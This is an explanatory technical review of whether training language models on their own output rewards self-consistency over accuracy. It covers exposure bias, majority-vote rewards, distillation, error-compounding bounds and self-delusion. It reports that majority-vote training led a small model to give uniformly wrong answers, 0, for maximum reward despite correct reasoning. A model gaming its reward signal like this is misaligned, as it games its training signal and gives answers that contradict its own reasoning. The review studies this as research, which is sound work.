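# Training language models on their own output: does it favour self-consistency over accuracy?

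## Teacher forcing, own prefixes and the source of the training signal

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. For most of its training it continues text that people wrote, but in use it continues text it has just produced, because each new token is added to the text it reads. A mistake early in an answer therefore becomes part of the text the model reads when producing the rest, and models sometimes continue as though the mistake were correct. Researchers disagree about whether training encourages this and, if so, which kind of training.

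One explanation for why a model sticks to its own mistakes is that it was trained on other people's text. In that text the preceding words are nearly always right, whatever the model has just predicted, so the model learns to rely on them, and when it generates text it relies on its own mistakes in the same way. Informal writing about language models often uses this argument to explain why an AI agent can write itself a false note and then keep acting on it. The research literature makes a narrower claim. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) argues that a model trained on one distribution of inputs and run on another is brittle, so its errors accumulate. A brittle model does badly after its own mistake, but not necessarily by continuing as if the mistake were correct. Both versions suggest the same remedy of training the model on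 its own output.

The opposing view is that training a model on its own output teaches it to be self-consistent rather than accurate. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding each answer that matched its own most frequent answer. They wrote that this objective "explicitly encourages consistency across outputs, independently of correctness". *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states as a proposition that, under such a reward, the probability of the answer the model already favours goes to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

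The complaint about other people's text concerns who wrote the prefix, the text a model has before it when it predicts the next token. The complaint about self-agreement concerns who supplies the target, the token or text that training pushes the model to produce after that prefix, or the score used in place of a target. A training method can change either one without changing the other. When a method changes both at once, it is hard to tell which change made the model better or worse.

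### Learning from reference text

The chain rule of probability splits the probability of a text into one factor per token:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Training looks for network settings that make the texts of a corpus probable. In practice it minimises the negative logarithm of this product, which turns the product into a sum:

L = −[log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)]

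Each term is zero when the model puts all its probability on the actual next token, and grows without limit as that token's probability falls towards zero.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a four-word vocabulary. Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The next word in the corpus is "all", so the loss at this position is −log 0.44, or about 0.82, and the update makes "all" slightly more likely there. The training procedure then discards the model's prediction and gives the model "So long and thanks for all" as the next prefix. This method is called teacher forcing, and it takes every prefix from the reference text rather than the model. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) credits it to Williams and Zipser (1989). Teacher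 forcing is also efficient, because the corpus fixes all the prefixes beforehand and a modern network can process every position of a text at once without generating anything.

Teacher forcing gives a model no direct reward for standing by an earlier guess, because its guesses never become part of the next prefix. The LessWrong post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes such training as "consequence-blind" because the training data does not depend on what the model does, so the model gains nothing by writing a token that would make later tokens easier to predict. (This independence breaks down once AI-generated text enters the corpus.) If teacher forcing does make a model trust its own mistakes too much, it must be because the model generalises a habit that was reasonable on reference text. This explanation also assumes that errors in the corpus are seldom followed by corrections, which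 is more true of textbook proofs than of forum threads.

During generation, from the second token on, the model continues a prefix that includes its own output. The usual method is sampling, in which the program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities. In the example, it draws "the" one time in three, and the model must then continue "So long and thanks for the". Nothing is wrong with that prefix, but the model generated its last word. After a few hundred tokens, the model has generated nearly all of the prefix. The loss on reference text is averaged only over reference prefixes, so it doesn't show how well the model predicts the next token after prefixes it mostly generated itself.

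### Exposure bias

Ranzato and colleagues named this discrepancy exposure bias. In their definition, it occurs when a model sees only the training data during training and never its own predictions. The idea of training on the model's own predictions was older, and they credited it to 2009 work by Daumé and others. Later authors often cite a second 2015 paper alongside theirs, *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. Ranzato and colleagues coined the term for small recurrent networks, but *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) still uses it for the prefix mismatch in large language models.

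"Exposure bias" refers both to a mismatch between training and generation and to the harm it is supposed to cause. The mismatch is built into the procedure, but the evidence on harm is divided. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) found a limited loss of quality when models continued their own text instead of human text, and the loss did not seem to grow as generation continued. Arora and colleagues found that errors did accumulate with length.

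Early remedies did little to settle whether the prefixes used in training were the problem. Ranzato and colleagues had the model write its own prefixes, but they also replaced the word-by-word target with a score for the whole sequence. The outputs improved, but either change could have been responsible. Arora and colleagues make a similar objection to a series of remedies that improved performance on various tasks without evidence that reduced exposure bias was the cause.

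*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) separates two complaints that are often conflated. The first is that errors compound during generation. This can happen even when the model predicts the next token nearly perfectly, and a program able to check and backtrack could then steer it to the right result. The second, more worrying complaint is that teacher forcing may fail to produce an accurate predictor in the first place, even on reference prefixes.

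### Scores in place of targets

Reinforcement learning does without the reference token. The model writes several complete answers to a problem, some procedure scores each of them, and the update makes the answers that scored above average likelier and the others less likely. For a problem x and an answer y with score r(y), the update follows

A(y) · ∇ log p(y | x), where A(y) = r(y) − the average score on that problem.

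The term log p(y | x) is the same sum of log probabilities as in teacher forcing, but the model itself wrote y, and the weight A(y) can be negative. The training target is therefore the model's own answer, and the score determines whether training makes that answer more or less likely.

The source of the score can determine whether training reinforces correct answers or discourages them. Suppose a model writes 32 answers to one problem, the number Shafayat and colleagues used, and 8 are correct. A program that knows the right answer scores those 8 as 1 and the rest as 0. The average score is 0.25, and subtracting it from each score gives the correct answers a weight of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Majority voting instead treats the most frequent answer as correct. If 12 of the 32 answers share the same wrong number, the average becomes 0.375, so those 12 get a weight of 0.625 and the 8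 correct ones get −0.375. If the correct answer had been the most common, both methods would have produced the same update. This helps explain how Shafayat and colleagues could match training on known answers early on, before accuracy collapsed in longer runs. A wrong vote on one problem may not ruin a training step, because each step averages over many problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) therefore examines whether the errors that voting introduces across a whole batch have a shared component.

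### Four training regimes

Crossing the source of the prefix with the source of the target or score gives four regimes that matter here.

| Who writes the prefix | Who supplies the target or score | Usual name | What training makes likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference text | Reference text | Teacher forcing | The token that follows in the reference |
| The model, in part or wholly | Reference text | Scheduled sampling | The reference token for that position, whatever the model wrote before it |
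| The model | An outside check | Reinforcement learning with known answers | The model's attempts that pass the check |
| The model | The model's own verdict | Self-training, majority-vote rewards | The attempts that the model's other answers or judgements favour |

In scheduled sampling, a coin flip at each step decides whether the model reads the true previous token or one it sampled. An outside check is a score that does not depend on the model's own opinion, such as one based on a known answer, a proof checker or a test suite. The best-known example is the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Its accuracy rewards came from matching answers and executing code, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Self-training here means training on the model's own output without such a check, so a text may count as right merely because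 the model wrote it. (Jurafsky and Martin use "self-training" for ordinary learning from a corpus.) The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that a majority vote among the model's own answers offers "no independent guarantee of correctness".

On-policy distillation, now widely used, falls between these rows. A small "student" model writes an answer, and a stronger "teacher" model supplies a target at each token. On-policy means that the current version of the student wrote the text; text from an earlier version represents the model less well as training proceeds. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) notes that the training objective specifies what to predict after a prefix but not where the prefix comes from, which is the distinction the table makes. Unlike the reference token in scheduled sampling,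 the teacher's target depends on what the student has written, which can be a weakness. In an example from Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher, which answered the question correctly by itself, penalised the phrases that led the student to the error but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from the preceding text. So even a competent teacher can leave a wrong conclusion unpenalised because it is consistent with an earlier error. *Meet Students Where They Are* proposes training teachers on student-written prefixes for a related reason, that strong performance alone does not guarantee reliable guidance on such prefixes.

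Finished models have usually gone through more than one of these kinds of training. DeepSeek-R1 began as a base model trained on text. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes the stages that followed: reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, fine-tuning on selected outputs of the resulting model mixed with other data, and more reinforcement learning in which a neural network scored part of the output. If such a model persists in its mistakes, we can't tell from its behaviour alone which stage was responsible.

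### Consistency, agreement and accuracy

The term "consistency" causes as much confusion as the training regimes do. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, reviewed research from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition. Three notions need separate names here. A sum can illustrate them: three crates of 17 bottles plus 9 loose bottles make 60 bottles.

- Consistency with its own text: a model writes that 3 × 17 is 41, and two lines later adds 9 to get 50.
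- Agreement among samples: asked the same question 32 separate times, the model answers 50 in 30 of them.
- Accuracy: the answer is 60, which a calculator can confirm.

Consistency within an answer, agreement between answers, and accuracy can each change without the others. A model that writes 41 and then corrects it to 51 becomes less consistent with its own text but more accurate. If a model makes a different error in each attempt and bases the rest of the answer on it, each answer is internally consistent, but the answers disagree.

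The term "self-consistency" can mislead, because in much of the literature it means agreement among samples. This usage comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), in which Wang, Wei and colleagues sampled 40 worked solutions per question and took the most common final answer. With Google's PaLM-540B, this raised accuracy on a set of grade-school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. They supposed that sound reasoning tends to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. As long as mistakes do vary in this way, that is a good reason to use the most common answer, but it is a weaker reason to train on it, since training can change how the model's mistakes are distributed.

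*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example in which a model's samples all agree, but the answers are wrong and contradict the model's own reasoning. It prints two answers from a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. One question is about a sugar solution and the other about the top speed of a wheel. In both, the reasoning reaches the right result, but the final answer is 0. All the samples gave 0, so the model received the maximum reward with zero accuracy. In this case at least, rewarding agreement among samples did not make the model more faithful to what it had already written.

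Consistency across separate requests is no more reliable as a guide to accuracy. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten leading models to produce something with a stated property and then judge whether it had that property. The models that agreed more with their own earlier output also repeated more physician-confirmed clinical mistakes. This correlation comes from ten models in one medical setting and does not show what in their training produced it.

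### What the different kinds of study can establish

Theoretical work can identify the conditions under which errors multiply, or under which a model ought to treat its own words as evidence, but experiments are needed to find out whether real models meet those conditions.

The easiest experiments change a model's prefix without changing the model. He and colleagues gave models human-written prefixes in place of their own and compared the continuations. Other experiments can plant an error in the prefix, or keep the words fixed and vary who appears to have written them. These experiments measure how much a model's output depends on its prefix, and a well-made one can distinguish a tendency to follow the model's own text from a tendency to follow any text. They cannot show that teacher forcing causes either tendency, because they do not vary the training.

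Training experiments can separate the effect of the prefixes from the effect of the score if they change one and hold the other fixed. *From the Inside Out* (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote its own prefixes in both arms while training on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. The score came from known answers in one arm and from majority votes in the other. The share of samples that gave the most common answer rose much faster under voting, but accuracy did not rise to match. This comparison isolates the effect of the score on agreement among samples. It does not measure the model's consistency with its own text, because a count of final answers cannot show whether the model became more likely to continue from an early mistake within a solution instead of correcting it.

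## Theory: how errors add up when a model continues its own text

In the simplest model of error accumulation, every step comes out right with the same probability p, and nothing repairs a wrong step. A step may be a token, a line of algebra or an action by an AI agent. The probability that t steps in a row are all right is pᵗ. Setting this equal to a required success rate s and solving for t gives the longest task that still succeeds at that rate:

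t = ln(s) / ln(p)

If the required success rate s is 0.5, a model that gets 99% of its steps right can manage about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can manage about 693. A small gain in per-step accuracy therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer. But at 99% per-step accuracy, raising the required success rate from 50% to 90% cuts the length from 69 steps to 10.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this arithmetic to argue that models which write one token at a time are "doomed". His slides from September 2025, reproduced in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, define e as the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, and give (1 − e)ⁿ as the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct. LeCun added that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He noted on the slide that the formula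 assumes independent errors. He had called that a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes. The argument also assumes that a model never recovers from an error.

### Independence and recovery

Part of the argument holds even if errors are not independent. If p is the probability that the model picks a right token after a prefix with no mistakes, the chain rule gives a probability of pᵗ that an answer of t tokens has no mistakes, whatever the model does after a mistake. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* makes the argument this way for tasks with a single right answer. With a 1% error rate per token, the chance of at least one wrong token in 200 is over 86%.

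The formula goes wrong when it uses one average error rate, p, for problems of unequal difficulty. Suppose the model makes no errors on the easier half of its problems and errs on 2% of steps in the harder half. The average error rate is still 1%, but the model completes 51% of 200-step answers without a mistake, while the formula predicts 13%.

Errors can also depend on each other within an answer, and this does more harm. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which each earlier error adds to the chance of the next. If q is the error rate after a clean prefix and c measures the effect of earlier errors, the error rate at step t is roughly

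q · (1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

With q = 0.001, the rate at step 100 is below 0.3% if c = 0.01 and about 12.5% if c = 0.05. The paper offers the formula as an intuition and doesn't fit c to data, so we can't tell from it which case is closer to real models. Experiments described later, which measure step accuracy on long tasks, bear on that question. The value of c doesn't affect the chance of a flawless answer, because c only matters after the first mistake.

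Whether a model can recover from an error matters more to LeCun's conclusion. A model that changes 41 to 51 in the bottle sum has written a wrong token but may still reach the right answer. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes a model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of returning. If the chance of leaving the track is 1% per step and the chance of returning is 10%, the chance of being on track levels off at about 91%. Under the formula without recovery, the chance of success after 693 steps is 0.1%. Miranda suggests comparing the two models on real success rates but reports no results.

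An outside check can help a model recover from errors. Suppose a perfect checker catches each wrong step and allows one retry. If the retry fails independently of the first attempt, a 1% error rate per step falls to 0.01%, and the length at which the model has a 50% chance of success rises from 69 steps to about 6,900. If the model repeats its mistake, the retry doesn't help. So (1 − e)ⁿ is the probability that a text contains no errors, but it equals the probability of a right answer only when no error can be repaired.

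### Bounds from imitation learning

Researchers in imitation learning had studied the same problem but allowed for recovery from errors. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert, such as a person driving a car. Its rule for choosing actions is called a policy, and the situation it faces at a given moment is called a state. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, records the states the expert visited and trains the program to predict the expert's action in each. Once the program is driving, its own actions determine which states come next.

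Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of this can grow with the square of the task's length. Let ε be the learner's average error rate on the states the expert visits, T the number of steps, and 1 the most that any step can cost. In the form given by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the result is

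extra cost compared with the expert ≤ T²ε

One factor of T comes from the chance of a slip, which is at most Tε over the whole run. The other comes from the steps after a slip, which may all go wrong because the learner may be in states the expert never visited, where its training guarantees nothing. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the chance of a slip is at most 10% and a slip can lead to at most 100 wrong steps, so the bound is 10.

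Some tasks come close to this. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹) / (4ε) + 1/2

which is about 4.7 for the same numbers. One task that produces exactly this count is to keep repeating the previous symbol, with two symbols to choose from. After a slip the learner goes on repeating the wrong symbol until a second slip happens to restore the right one. On average a slip comes halfway through the run, which is why the result is near 5 instead of 10.

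Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It starts with ordinary behaviour cloning. The learner then acts, and the expert labels each state the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. These pairs join the dataset, the learner trains on all of it, and the cycle repeats. The extra cost is then at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error rate on states the learner itself visits and u is the most extra cost that a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

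If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1, so with T = 100 and ε = 0.001 the bound is 0.1 instead of 10, ignoring the constant. This comparison slightly favours DAgger, since an error rate of 0.1% may be harder to reach on the learner's own states than on the expert's. The improvement also depends on the expert being able to recover from the learner's mistakes. If a car is drifting towards the verge, an expert driver can steer it back, so u is small. If it has gone over a cliff, no driver can recover it, so u can be as large as T and the bound is again quadratic in T.

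In DAgger, the learner's actions determine which states are collected, and the expert's labels teach it what to do in them. If the learner's own actions were used as the targets, training would make its mistakes more likely. In text, a state might be a solution containing "3 × 17 is 41", and a useful label is a continuation that corrects it. Because the learner writes only the prefix and the expert supplies the target, DAgger's guarantee does not support training a model on its own verdicts. The label must also show how to recover from the learner's mistake, which the teacher's targets in the frying-pan example did not do once the student had gone wrong.

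The quadratic argument is still used for language models. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) uses it to explain why web agents trained on a teacher's text go wrong when they act on their own. Errors can grow faster in robotics, where actions are continuous, so a learner is never exactly right. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that small errors can compound as 2ᵀ. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) obtain only polynomial growth when they round the actions to a fixed set of values, provided that the physical system is stable and the policy is smooth. Text has no physical system to amplify an error, so the harm a wrong token does depends on how the model responds to it.

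### Measuring accumulated error in text

Arora and colleagues showed how language generation corresponds to imitation learning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the expert is whatever process wrote the corpus. Behaviour cloning trains a model to predict the expert's actions in the expert's states. With a logarithmic loss, this is the same as teacher forcing.

To measure accumulation, they defined the error at a prefix as the average of log(o/p) over the tokens the expert would write there, where o is the expert's probability for a token and p the model's. This is zero when the two agree. Averaging it over reference prefixes gives ε. Adding it up over prefixes that the model generated gives the regret, the total error of a generated text. Without accumulation, the regret over l tokens would be lε, so they reported the excess:

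(regret − lε) / (lε)

This requires an expert that can assign probabilities after any prefix, including ones no person would write. Arora and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the WikiText-103 corpus as a stand-in for the expert, and tested the smallest GPT-2 on 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each, with texts of up to 512 tokens. The excess grew roughly in proportion to the length of the text. The excess was 61% when the program always took the most probable token, 39% with ordinary sampling, and 25% with sampling at a higher temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely to be picked. The model and its ε were the same in all three cases, so the way a program picks tokens can more than double the excess.

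They describe the total's growth as near-quadratic. That matches the shape of the worst case, but the size is far smaller, since a regret of T²ε at 100 tokens would be an excess of 9,900%. The exact percentages are also doubtful, for two reasons. The stand-in expert is itself a small model trained by teacher forcing, so its probabilities may be unreliable after unusual prefixes. And the original bound requires the cost of each step to be at most 1, whereas log(o/p) has no upper limit.

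Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's quality, does not measure how errors accumulate, because it is the exponential of the average loss per token on held-out reference text. In the GPT-2 experiments, the logarithm of perplexity correlated almost perfectly with ε (0.9997) but much less with the regret per token (0.40).

### What the logarithmic loss changes

The T²ε bound takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, started from the number of demonstrations, n, and asked how far a learner trained with the logarithmic loss falls short of the expert. For an expert that always does the same thing in the same state, the shortfall is at most

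8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward a run can earn, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The length T does not appear. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T instead of T².

The proof is based on the first disagreement between learner and expert. Before that, both have taken the same actions and can have met the same states, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever one chooses the actions. If that chance is low on the expert's runs, it is also low on the learner's. The older analysis bounded this chance by multiplying the average step error by T. Training with the logarithmic loss fits the probability of whole runs, which lets Foster and colleagues bound the chance of disagreement directly. T²ε is still a correct bound for a given ε,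 but it is a poor estimate of how well this kind of training does with n demonstrations.

This result depends on three conditions. Some setting of the learner's parameters must reproduce the expert exactly, the same parameters must be used at every step (as in the transformers behind most language models), and the expert must be deterministic. The last condition fails for ordinary text, where many continuations are acceptable. If the expert varies its actions, the guarantee is still independent of length when the whole text receives a single bounded score, but the shortfall shrinks only as 1/√n. If each step is rewarded separately, the number of demonstrations needed can grow as T², and in the worst case asking the expert what it would do in the states the learner reaches does not help.

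In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer runs made the imitator no worse, as the theory predicts. But in the test closest to language, where a small transformer learned to close sequences of brackets in the right order, the imitator fell further short of the expert as the sequences got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer sequences needing a more complex expert. The expert network's weights also grew with length, which fits that explanation.

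They also found that the expert's labels can help for a reason unrelated to length. In a two-step task they constructed, the expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. A learner that can ask the expert what to do after its own mistakes soon learns the correction, while one that sees only demonstrations has to learn the hard first action, which may take arbitrarily many examples.

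### When no setting of the model fits the data

A language model of limited size cannot match the distribution of all the text on the internet. For this case, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares the trained model with the best one its architecture allows. It measures error by the squared Hellinger distance, a bounded measure of how much two probability distributions over whole texts differ. Even with unlimited data, next-token training can produce a model whose error is larger than the best model's by a factor of order T, where T is the length of the text in tokens. This result assumes that no candidate model gives a real token a vanishingly small probability. Otherwise, the factor can be infinite.

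The data contain enough information to do better. Rohatgi and colleagues describe an estimator whose error stays within a constant factor of the best model's, but it has to compare candidate models against each other and is impractical to compute. They also prove that any method that builds the model one position at a time can have an error larger than the best model's by a factor of order T, whatever loss it uses. That proof uses separate parameters for each position and a best model whose error is only 2⁻ᵀ, so it applies only indirectly to transformers.

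*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with shared parameters in which exposure bias plays no part. Each text is 10,000 tokens long, and each token is 0 or 1. After nearly every prompt the tokens are fair coin flips, but after one prompt in 10,000 they are all 1. A single parameter θ between 0 and 1 controls the model. At θ = 0, the model is exactly right on the common prompts and wrong only on the rare one. At θ = 1, each token in the model's output is 1 with probability 0.5025 after common prompts and 0.73 after the rare prompt.

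Next-token training results in θ = 1. The rare prompt contributes 10,000 tokens' worth of loss whenever it occurs, so moving to θ = 1 lowers the average loss per text by about 0.38 on that prompt and raises it by only about 0.125 on the common prompts. On the common prompts, which account for almost every text, the model now writes about 5,025 ones instead of the correct 5,000, a shift of half a standard deviation. Its output on the rare prompt is no more useful, because at a probability of 0.73 per token it will practically never write 10,000 ones in a row. No token in this example depends on an earlier one, so the model's earlier mistakes cannot cause later ones. Error that grows with length is therefore not by itself evidence of exposure bias.

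Jiang and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for simple models with two possible tokens and fixed features. It reduces the worst-case factor from order T to order √T. Ignoring constants, the factor falls from 10,000 to 100 at the example's length. Under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient method that returns a model of the same kind can do better in general.

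Whether the factor of T is a real defect depends on how error is measured. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, measure the distance between distributions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which next-token training minimises. On this measure, the trained model is nearly as good as the best available one at any length, and length affects only the amount of data needed. Xu and colleagues call the factor of T a "metric-induced artifact". Jiang and colleagues reply that even the best achievable KL score can be poor. In their example, the KL divergence of the best θ stays above a constant at every length, while the best squared Hellinger distance shrinks as 1/T. Coming close to the best KL score is therefore of little use if the model that achieves it gets almost every text slightly wrong.

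The KL divergence helps explain when good predictions on reference text are enough. By the chain rule, the divergence between whole texts equals the sum of the per-token divergences on reference prefixes, with no term for the model's own prefixes. If the divergence is 0.001 per token, the sum over 100 tokens is 0.1. Pinsker's inequality then guarantees that the average of any quality score between 0 and 1 falls by at most about 0.22 when the model writes the text itself. Over 10,000 tokens the sum is 10, and the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. Teacher forcing can therefore produce a model that generates well, but the accuracy it needs per token rises with the length of the text.

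### Counting errors and agreeing with them

None of these results predicts that a model will treat its own mistake as true. Suppose a model writes "3 × 17 is 41", a prefix that never occurs in the reference text. The model could then build on the mistake, correct it or drift into nonsense without changing ε, and the T²ε bound would hold in each case.

Agreeing with an error can cause further errors. In the task of repeating the previous symbol, the learner's mistakes accumulate because it keeps copying the first one. A learner that guessed at random after the first mistake would make about half as many. In a sample that Arora and colleagues print, GPT-2 continued an article about a Union blockade in the American Civil War by writing that the British and the Americans had broken the blockade on 23 December, then repeated the sentence over and over. But a regret score counts such a loop in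 the same way as a series of unrelated errors. To predict whether a model will agree with its own earlier text, a theory has to describe what the model infers from that text. Work on causal confusion does this for imitation learners that mistake their own last action for a reason to repeat it.

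## Theory: why a model may take its own words as evidence

Programs that learn to drive by copying people often learn to repeat their own last action. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) cites reports of this behaviour, known as latching, in steering, braking and acceleration. In recordings of human drivers, a car that is braking usually keeps braking, because the driver has a reason that the recording may not show. The program learns this pattern correctly, but if the program itself started braking by chance, there may be no reason to continue.

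*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) extends this reasoning to any model that learns to predict a sequence and then generates one, including language models. Writers know things their readers don't, so a good predictor uses their words as evidence of those hidden facts. If a waiter writes that the restaurant serves tacos, it probably does. If the model generates the same sentence, the sentence carries no information about the menu, but the model predicts the next word with the same formula and so treats its own sentence as evidence too. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

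### The prize-or-frog problem

Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize in it and the other with a frog, and either arrangement is equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The model trains on records of the expert's play, which show the box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew. Call the prize's box θ and the opened box a. Then

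P(θ = 1) = P(θ = 2) = 1/2

P(a | θ) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise

Before the expert moves, the model can only give each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule locates the prize:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) · P(θ = 1) / P(a = 1) = (1 · 1/2) / (1/2) = 1

The model therefore predicts a prize with certainty, P(prize | a) = 1. It is right, because the expert never finds a frog.

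When the model plays in the expert's place, it samples a box at random, applies the same formula to its own choice, and again gets P(prize | a) = 1, whichever box it picked. But it will find a frog half the time. More records of the expert's play would not help, because the model already predicts them as well as anyone could without knowing θ.

The correct calculation distinguishes seeing something happen from making it happen. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a lawn sprinkler whose use depends on the season. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer something about the season, and so about the chance of rain. Someone who turns it on learns nothing about either. The notation do(a) marks the case of turning it on. It means that something outside the system set the value of a, so the usual causes of a no longer explain it.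 The model's own choice of box is of this kind, because the model chose without knowing θ. The choice leaves both positions of the prize equally likely, and if the model opened box 1,

P(prize | do(a)) = 1 · P(θ = 1) + 0 · P(θ = 2) = 1/2

After an action a and a result o, the two calculations differ by a single factor:

Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

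The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Intervening drops P(a | θ), the evidence from the choice itself, and keeps the evidence from the result. If the model opens box 1 and finds a frog, intervening leads it to conclude that the prize is in box 2. Conditioning gives both positions zero probability, because no expert would have found a frog, so it yields no prediction.

The right calculation depends on which event causes the other. If someone puts the prize in whichever box the player has chosen, the choice reveals where the prize is. Fiction works the same way. When a model writing a story gives the detective a grey coat, the coat is grey from then on, and the model is right to agree with its earlier text. But stating the year of a treaty has no effect on the year, so the model isn't justified in agreeing with a date just because it wrote that date earlier.

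### When feedback does not correct the guess

A model that gets feedback on its choices can still stick with a wrong one. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, where one arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the training records pulled the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The model played three runs of 20 rounds with each calculation. With conditioning, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. In one of them, it pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although that arm paid out only five times. With intervening, it ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three runs.

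The probabilities explain why the model kept choosing an arm after it failed. When the model treats its own pull as an expert's, the pull multiplies the odds that this arm is the best, compared with any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the pull yields no reward, that result multiplies the odds by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. A failed pull therefore doubles the odds in favour of that arm, since 6 × 1/3 = 2. When the model treats its pull as an intervention, only the factor of 1/3 remains.

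Swamy and colleagues ran the same game for 2,000 steps and varied how often the expert and the feedback were wrong. They found sharp boundaries between settings where the model trained on demonstrations matched the expert and settings where it did not. The same arithmetic suggests why more reliable feedback helps. If the feedback were wrong 5% of the time instead of 25%, a failure would divide the odds by 19, which outweighs the factor of 6. A less reliable expert also helps, because the model's own choices are then weaker evidence. In a setting where imitation failed, the model picked an arm at random and pulled it for the rest of the run, so it was right in one run out of five.

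They also prove that a learner can do better if it trains on histories it produced itself. In the long run, its average shortfall is at most εH, where ε is its remaining error on its own histories and H is an upper bound on how much the expert would lose while recovering from one mistake. The bound for a learner trained only on demonstrations adds up its errors over the whole run, including its early guesses, and on some problems the shortfall is that large. The better guarantee brings the learner level with the expert only if the learner's history eventually reveals the hidden fact and its mistakes are recoverable.

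Experiments with simulated running robots were consistent with this. The expert saw the target speed from the start. In one task the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slow, and in the other it didn't see the target until step 200. Giving the learner the last five steps of history made behaviour cloning worse on average but caused no sharp decline with DAgger, which uses the learner's own histories.

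### When no delusion arises

A model can condition on its own actions without harm if the expert acted only on information the model also has. In the box game, both calculations give the same prediction if the model is shown θ before it chooses. They also differ little when the observations reveal the hidden fact almost completely, as a long and detailed prompt may do for a language model.

Sometimes the demonstrator starts out knowing no more than the learner. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained a network on records of an expert that faced five linked variables without knowing the links. The expert first changed each variable in turn to see what happened, then used the results to make one variable as high as possible. The network learned from these records alone, yet it came close to the best possible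 score even when the crucial link, from variable D to variable E, had never occurred in training. The expert's experiments followed a fixed routine that didn't depend on any knowledge hidden from the learner, so the learner could run them itself.

Written text also varies in how much of the writer's evidence it shows. A proof with every step written out shows the reader most of it, but when a writer looks up a date and states it without the source, the reader can't see why the date is trustworthy. The theory therefore predicts more self-delusion in a model about facts that writers look up than about conclusions they derive on the page.

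### From boxes to sentences

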